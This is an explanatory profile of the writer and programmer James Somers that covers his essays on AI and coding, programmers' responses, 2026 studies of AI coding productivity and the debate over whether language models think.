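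Employers had always chosen Somers for his ability to solve "fiddly little programming puzzles", and suddenly that ability mattered less. He wrote that he wanted to compose a eulogy for coding, and asked what would become of something he had given so much of his life to. Programmers had long displaced other workers, and sometimes one another, and the usual advice was to keep learning and stay ahead of the tide. He called this "Sound advice—until there's a tsunami." He had also learned by solving such puzzles. He had decided that programming depended less on knowledge or skill than on patience, or maybe obsession, and GPT-4 removed many of the obstacles that called for patience.

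Even so, he felt somewhat more secure in his profession than before. In the passage reprinted by Longreads, he argues that a layperson can't use GPT-4 the way a programmer can, and that cheaper software will mean more software, which programmers will have to design, configure and maintain. A friend called this moment "the revenge of the so-so programmer". Somers had failed many classic coding interviews, but considered himself relatively good at knowing what was worth building, what users liked and how to communicate.

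His own stories don't fit this argument well. Somers describes Ben as a much worse programmer than himself, and worse than GPT-4, but says that Ben with GPT-4 was "a dangerous thing". Ben got more out of the model than Somers because he had spent more time with it. If a few months' practice could outweigh a career of programming, programming experience offered less protection than Somers supposed.

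He concluded that the thing to teach might be a spirit more than a skill, and he ended the essay with "Hacking is forever." He supposed that people like him would have fiddled with waterwheels and crop varieties in a farming society, and with glass, dyes and clocks in Newton's time. Many pioneers of neural networks had played with radios as children, and he thought the next generation might spend their nights inside the AI systems that their parents regarded as black boxes.

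### How programmers responded

Willison (2023), in *A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft*, mostly agreed, and found the essay more nuanced than its headline. He expected AI to make learning to code much less frustrating, and hoped this would bring in many more people. He liked Somers's remark about patience best. But that remark can also support a gloomier conclusion, because someone who never has to endure the obstacles may not develop the patience.

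Ben Werdmuller, in a short post with the same title as the essay, shared Somers's feeling but didn't think coding was going away. In his experience, AI was replacing software libraries more than the main body of a program. Instead of looking for a library with the function he needed, he could ask AI for a function that fitted better. He worried that people maintain and improve libraries, but it wasn't clear that anyone was doing so for code a model had written once for one user. If models then learned from more and more of that code, programming might stagnate.

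Clark, whose design firm, Big Medium, was already using AI to write and translate code, thought programmers would shift their attention from how to build something to what to build and why. A programmer's post on audacious.blog, *a eulogy for coding in the age of gpts*, similarly proposes teaching children to break a problem into pieces that a computer can handle. This is more definite than teaching a spirit, and close to what Somers had to do with GPT-4.

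A software engineer who commented on Kottke's link to the essay wrote that by the time he could explain a task accurately enough for an AI, he had done most of the work and might as well code it himself. Slashdot readers disagreed about how big the change was. One compared GPT-4 to the first compilers, which had made programmers far more productive without replacing them, while another, with 37 years of experience, was considering a new career.

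### Programmers' work by 2026

The engineer's objection was reasonable in 2023, but models now write much more of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are packages of proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to a program. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

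They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and adjusted for changes among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If a developer's output rose by 40% while those colleagues' rose by 10%, the estimated gain from AI would be 1.4 divided by 1.1, or about 27%. The measured gain was about 12% when a developer first used the tools, and it grew with practice. Output per person approached double only in the tenth month after the announcement. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

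This slow rise fits Somers's comparison with learning an instrument. The company had given its staff unlimited use of the tools, so He et al. treat the result as closer to an upper bound than an average. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Somers had expected people to keep doing design and maintenance. The gains were indeed concentrated in newer projects and almost absent from old code, where maintenance is hardest. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so the lighter review did no visible harm during the study.

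The amount of code also grew more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among those who adopted every kind of AI tool, up to agents that work unattended, recorded code changes rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases, the versions made ready for users, by only 30%.

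Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither replaces the other well. In a simple model with that elasticity and equal weight on code and human effort, doubling the code without more human effort raises finished output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only about 26%. On this evidence, Somers was right that programmers would still be needed after writing code became easy, at least until AI takes over the later stages too.

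His prediction that software would proliferate has partly come true. More new apps are appearing in most of the large app stores the researchers examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them. Either many of the new apps aren't very good, or people haven't found them yet. Either way, the skill Somers claimed for himself, knowing what is worth building, remains scarce.

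The evidence for "the revenge of the so-so programmer" is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, while He and colleagues found similar gains at every level of seniority. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), an analysis in Science of code from about 160,000 developers, found that the benefits went mainly to experienced, senior programmers. However, none of these studies measured taste or communication. Somers was also an experienced programmer who was so-so only at puzzles.

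Programmers still disagree about whether the work AI leaves them is the good part. In *What do coders do after AI?*, Dash (2026) argues that language models "take away the drudgery and leave the human, soulful parts to you". The division was less clear to Somers, who had always found the fiddly parts of programming "the most calming, and the most essential". Dash recognises this too, and describes a smaller group of coders, himself included, who have usually programmed since childhood and do it on nights and weekends. The craftsmen among them may keep their jobs and still grieve, because the work is turning into describing software and testing the result.

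The larger group took up coding as a stable, well-paid career, and Dash expects layoffs to devastate them. He says that 700,000 people in technology have been laid off over the last few years, but that some employers use AI as a pretext for cuts they already wanted to make. He advises "hackers with soul" to use the new tools to build things independently. This is close to the spirit Somers wanted to teach, but it is less useful to people who need the salary and never wanted to program at weekends.

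## The argument that language models think, and Somers's work from 2024 to 2026

In late 2024 The New Yorker published Somers's "A Revolution in How Robots Learn", about robots that learn physical skills from data instead of following programmed movements. In one common method, a person repeatedly guides a robot's arms through a task such as folding a shirt, and a neural network learns to predict the next movement from what the robot's cameras record. Language models learn to predict words in much the same way. A year later Somers wrote about whether this kind of prediction amounts to thinking.

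His answer, "The Case That A.I. Is Thinking", appeared in The New Yorker in November 2025. This account of the essay is second-hand and draws mainly on *When it Comes to AI*, a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, and on passages that Rapaport (2026) quotes in *Has AI Succeeded?*, a paper on language models and the Turing test.

### A compressed model of the world

Somers defines thinking as using a compressed model of the world to predict what will happen. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, and the argument is that the model can't do this well without compressing its training text. Somers talked to experts who study how these models work, and what they described resembles his definition, so the models think in this sense.

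The definition comes largely from Eric Baum's *What is Thought?*, which Somers read as a student. Baum treats the mind as a program that evolution produced. An animal might meet far more situations than its genes or brain could list, so the program has to be short compared with what it handles. Baum argues that a short program can succeed only by exploiting real structure in the world, and that meaning comes from this. His theory covers animals as well as people, and extends beyond language. He relied heavily on James Gould's *The Animal Mind*, which Somers recommends for its "impressive displays of animal intelligence".

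Newport points to a similar view in *On Intelligence* (2004), in which the computer designer Jeff Hawkins argues that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to sense. If someone moves a front door's handle by an inch, the owner notices when reaching for it, because the brain expected it to be somewhere else.

Addition is a small example of compression. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. A child learns the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and can then rebuild the whole table. The child can also use the rule to add 1,234 and 5,678, a sum the table doesn't contain. For Baum, a short description does more than save space because it can also handle new cases.

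Prediction and compression are mathematically almost the same task. If a model gives the next word a probability of p, an efficient code needs log₂(1/p) bits to record that word. An untrained model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 words needs about 15.6 bits for each one. After "The capital of France is", a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 90% needs about 0.15 bits to record it. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total number of bits, so as a model gets better at predicting its training text, it also gets better at compressing it.

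### Whether prediction is enough

Tide tables are an awkward case for Somers's definition. They predict the height of the sea years ahead, using a formula that adds up a few dozen waves, which follow the regular motions of the moon and sun. The formula is a compressed model of part of the world, yet nobody supposes that it thinks. Somers could reply that the formula covers one subject, while a language model has to cover anything people write about. But then breadth matters as well as prediction, and he would need to specify how much breadth is enough.

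The novelist Sloan (2025) raised a different objection in *Thinking modes*, shortly before the essay appeared. Newer language models have "thinking" modes, in which they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Sloan observed that a model can think this way only by producing more text, while a person who is thinking often falls silent. This matters less to Somers's argument, because the prediction Somers means takes place inside the network, before the model outputs any word.

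Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, thinks intelligence requires much more than prediction. He lists eighteen things a machine should be able to do before an expert calls it intelligent, including making plans of its own, acting without a prompt, revising its beliefs and caring about truth. He offers these as research goals and admits that the models may already have reached some of them. Planning may be one, since programmers now routinely give whole tasks to agents built on language models. Truth is a more serious problem for Somers, because training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write many false things. Most writing is about the world, so a compressed model of human writing overlaps with a compressed model of the world, but the two are not the same.

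Hofstadter, who had changed his mind about these systems by 2023, told Somers that they "do things that are very much like thinking", though "in a somewhat alien way". Rapaport quotes this and likewise thinks that language models, if they are intelligent at all, have a different kind of intelligence from ours. Somers's definition is compatible with this view because it doesn't require a machine to predict the same way a person does.

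### From compression to understanding

Baum's argument depends on a description being short, and a large language model is not obviously a short description. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, roughly 37 for each of the model's 405 billion weights. The model can't have stored all of that text word for word, but it has room for some of it.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built a set of models for studying this kind of memorization. They trained standard models on a large body of English text, and trained others the same way but with extra material inserted, such as passages from books. If a model can complete an inserted passage and its standard counterpart can't, the difference must be due to the inserted passage.

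A network can also begin by memorizing and find the rule later. *training dynamics*, an online essay about how networks change as they learn, describes this phenomenon, called grokking. The network first memorizes the answer to every training example. After much more training on the same examples, it suddenly gets new ones right too, as if it had learned something like the rule. The usual demonstration resembles the table of sums. Researchers train a small network on some of the sums in a kind of clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 makes 2, and test it on the rest. So training to predict can produce the compression that Baum had in mind, but "forces" is too strong a word, since a network can get every training example right without learning any rule.

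Compression can also lose important information. Rapaport searched Google for the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI-written summary described him as an actor, comedian and associate professor of science and technology policy. It had combined two people named David Alan Grier, an actor and a professor. A single entry is shorter, and none of the facts in it were invented, but anyone who understood who these people were would have kept them separate.

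Somers asks how convincing the illusion of understanding has to be "before you stop calling it an illusion". He used to be stricter about this. On his reading list, he recommends a memoir by the physicist Richard Feynman partly for Feynman's "hard reflex against the illusion of understanding". Rapaport gives a good reason to keep that reflex. A user pretending to be Hamlet once talked to Eliza, a simple chat program from the 1960s that mostly turned people's sentences back on them. Near the end, Eliza repeated an earlier remark, which happened to fall next to a new one, and the combination made the user see the play differently. The insight was the user's own, prompted by a coincidence. If a program that simple could impress someone, a convincing conversation is weak evidence of understanding, and it makes sense to look at the mechanism as well.

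### What researchers find inside

Rapaport allows that training may lead language models to form some sort of model of the world, but he doubts that they use it. In the 2026 experiment with Hofstadter's letter strings, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, transplanting internal activity between runs shifted the models' answers. The transplant should have made no difference if the models had represented the rule without using it. This directly supports Somers's claim about what goes on inside these systems, but only in a narrow case, since a rule about the alphabet is far less than a model of the world.

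Findings about single parts of a network can also look neater than they are. *training dynamics* cites the example of a brain cell that seemed to respond only to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Researchers who looked more closely found that its responses were inconsistent and depended on context.

Somers also reports the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's view that machine learning has taught more about intelligence than neuroscience has. Twelve years earlier, in Somers's first magazine profile, Hofstadter had complained that nobody learned anything about Kasparov's mind from Deep Blue. Tsao's claim is nearly the opposite, and whether it holds depends on how much neural networks have in common with brains. Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of an online book about intelligence, discusses some of the objections, including that connections carrying signals backwards dominate the brain's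 cortex, while simple artificial networks send signals only forwards.

The chapter's answer is that a large enough network of simple units can, in principle, approximate a network of realistic neurons. That is a mathematical result about what such networks could do, and it doesn't establish that trained ones work like brains. The chapter's other reply, which helps Tsao more, is that researchers have devised versions of backpropagation that a brain could plausibly carry out. There is some evidence that brains learn by rules of this kind. Even if trained networks don't work like brains, it was a discovery about intelligence that training a network to predict text could produce so much ability.

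### Understanding without an inner life

Somers separates thinking from consciousness. "I do not believe that ChatGPT has an inner life," he writes, and yet it "seems to know what it's talking about". He calls understanding, or having a grasp of what is going on, "an underappreciated kind of thinking". He thinks people have misjudged AI because they picture thought as something conscious, like a Joycean inner monologue or the flow of memories in a Proustian daydream.

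Newport admired the essay, mainly for its method. He compared it with remarks by the biologist Bret Weinstein on Joe Rogan's podcast. Weinstein first observed that a language model picks up the meanings of words somewhat as a baby does from the conversations around it, and Newport accepts this. Weinstein then described the model as "running little experiments" to find out what it should say if it wants certain things to happen. He said that a baby becomes conscious at some point, and that a model may do so too without anyone knowing when, because there is no good test.

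Newport answers that the network stays fixed once training ends, so the same network produces every word of every response. He says it can't experiment, want anything, plan or learn, does no computing of its own accord, and has no updatable model of its world. He concludes that it "certainly cannot be considered conscious". He agrees with Somers that a fixed network can still hold a great deal of knowledge and understanding.

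Newport calls Somers's approach modern because Somers looked at the mechanism and reasoned from what he found. He calls Weinstein's "pre-modern" because Weinstein watched the behaviour, made up a story to explain it and drew conclusions from the story, like people who attributed lightning to the gods and decided they should make sacrifices.

Newport is right that the weights stay fixed, but this doesn't support all of his conclusions. As one reader replied under his post, an agent runs a language model in a loop, where it acts, sees the result and acts again. The whole system can therefore try something and change course without any change to the weights. A failure to learn doesn't rule out consciousness either. People with severe amnesia are conscious even though they can't form lasting new memories.

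Rapaport disagrees with Newport about the value of looking inside a model. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, without inspecting neurons, and he thinks the same applies to judging machines. He adds that describing a language model as predicting the next word is like describing him as firing neurons while he writes an essay. Both descriptions are true, but neither is a reason to deny that something more is going on. This supports Somers against people who dismiss the models as autocomplete, though Rapaport concludes that current models fall short of intelligence and that people should be slow to trust them.

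Whether language models are conscious is a separate dispute. Somers's argument doesn't depend on it, because a system could predict and understand, in his sense, whether or not it feels anything. 80,000 Hours' *Ted Chiang is wildly overconfident about AI consciousness* replies to the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compared being open to conscious language models with being open to the possibility that Microsoft Word is conscious, or that consciousnesses lie dormant in saved transcripts. It argues that Word can do far less of what people can do than a language model can, and that a saved file computes nothing, but it leaves open whether language models are conscious.

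### Emily Bender's objection

The linguist Emily Bender rejects the vocabulary of this debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never named a coherent set of technologies. She says John McCarthy and his colleagues coined it for a grant proposal, to tie together problems as different as programming languages and artificial neurons and to set themselves apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech or match photographs of faces. She says these are separate, purpose-built systems, and that lumping them together creates the illusion of one thing that can learn flexibly. She adds that talk of thinking machines also relies on what audiences remember from science fiction.

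Bender warns that discussions of AI without a working definition risk incoherence. Somers largely avoids this because he defines thinking and applies the definition to one technology, the language model, though his essay's title attributes thinking to "A.I." in general. Her point about purpose-built systems is weaker for language models, because the same chatbot can translate a letter, write a program and read handwriting in a photograph.

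An older argument of Bender's contradicts Somers more directly. In a 2021 paper that Rapaport quotes, she and her co-authors wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data had never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Rapaport notices that this explanation implies a remedy, which is to include a listener in training. Companies have since done this at least partly, by training chatbots on people's reactions to their answers. Bender's explanation also doesn't rule out that a network can learn about the world from text alone. The letter-string experiment is some evidence that networks represent and use more than the surface of what they read.

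### The dangers and pace of AI

There is little published evidence of what Somers thinks about AI's dangers. Published accounts of his 2025 essay mention no forecast and no position on catastrophic risk or regulation. The software developer Manton Reece, who liked the essay, found in it "the fear that we aren't that special", a worry more about human standing than about safety. Somers suspected in 2017 that AI progress might level off. In 2023 he compared AI's effect on programmers to a tsunami, and in April 2026 he wrote in passing that "we have actually good AI".

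### Less time at the screen

That remark opens *The paper computer* (Somers, 2026), a blog post about using AI to spend less time on computers. Somers would like to answer the day's simple emails with a pen, by ticking a box to accept an invitation or writing down a date for a meeting. He would also like to mark up a printed draft on his couch and have the notes scanned and sent off. He wrote the first draft of the post by hand in a small notebook, and ChatGPT transcribed it almost perfectly.

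He arranges complicated outlines with real note cards, because he can stack, cut or draw on them without anyone having programmed those options. But he isn't willing to give up some conveniences that paper lacks. A large wall calendar may be the best way to plan a big project, yet he doesn't see how he would keep one up to date, so like almost everyone else he uses a virtual calendar that adds events by itself. He credits Bret Victor, whose ideas had also featured in Somers's article on software failures, with explaining that screens are small and antisocial and offer far fewer ways to handle things than physical objects do. Somers would settle for a phone that turned into a single-purpose device for whatever he had picked it up to do.

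He also describes a conversation with a roboticist whose converted excavator can lift a boulder, scan its surface and calculate how it will settle in a wall. The roboticist hoped such machines would make it practical again to build with natural materials, as farmers in New England once did with loose stones. Somers was moved by the idea of a future that feels "less futuristic than pastoral", though he isn't sure it will happen or that people will want it.

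His job at Jane Street has meanwhile brought him closer to the technology. The firm's blog lists nothing by Somers between January 2023 and May 2026, when he published *strace-ui, Bonsai_term, and the TUI renaissance*, about the return of programs that run in a terminal, the plain text window where programmers type commands. One of them, strace-ui, shows the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. Ian Henry, a developer at the firm, had looked for such a tool in 2017, found none, and never thought it worth the trouble to build one. With AI agents and Bonsai_term, the firm's own toolkit for terminal programs, he could make a working prototype in less than ten minutes.

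The expect tests that Somers described in his 2023 post suited these agents well. A terminal program's whole screen is text, so a test can print what the user would see after each step. An agent can run the test, read the result and correct its own mistakes, which is very close to the "little experiments" that Newport said a deployed model couldn't run. Much of the remaining work on strace-ui went into things the tests didn't show, such as whether scrolling felt fast enough.

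The post calls it something of a mystery that the models wrote code so well for such an obscure toolkit, and suggests that the tests may be part of the explanation. If so, feedback from the tests helped the models, which can't have seen many finished programs of this kind to copy from. Developers at the firm were starting a handful of new terminal programs every day.

On 30 September 2026 Somers published four posts about the work of that summer's interns, an overview and three on machine-learning projects. One is about activation checkpointing, which saves memory during training. Backpropagation needs the signals that each layer produced during the forward pass, and a large network produces many of them. With a hundred layers, a program can keep the signals from every tenth layer and recalculate the rest in groups of ten as it works backwards. It then holds about twenty sets of signals at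 a time instead of a hundred, but has to do roughly one extra forward pass. Another post describes an attempt to reduce memorization in language models, which makes it hard to tell how much a model has really compressed. The last is about whether a type of model that gradually turns random noise into realistic data can generate market data.

On his website, Somers calls himself a writer and programmer. The newest item there is a Word of the Day that he writes for Bracket City, a puzzle game made by his friend Ben. Readers have to finish the day's puzzle before they can sign up for it. He thinks most word-of-the-day emails are lame and feature useless words. He has long cared about definitions, and in an earlier essay, which more than 130,000 people have read, he recommends the 1913 edition of Noah Webster's dictionary over modern ones. His example is "fustian", which the New Oxford defines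 as pompous or pretentious speech or writing. Webster's adds that the words are "above the dignity of the thoughts or subject", and Somers argues that the New Oxford leaves out the part that matters.
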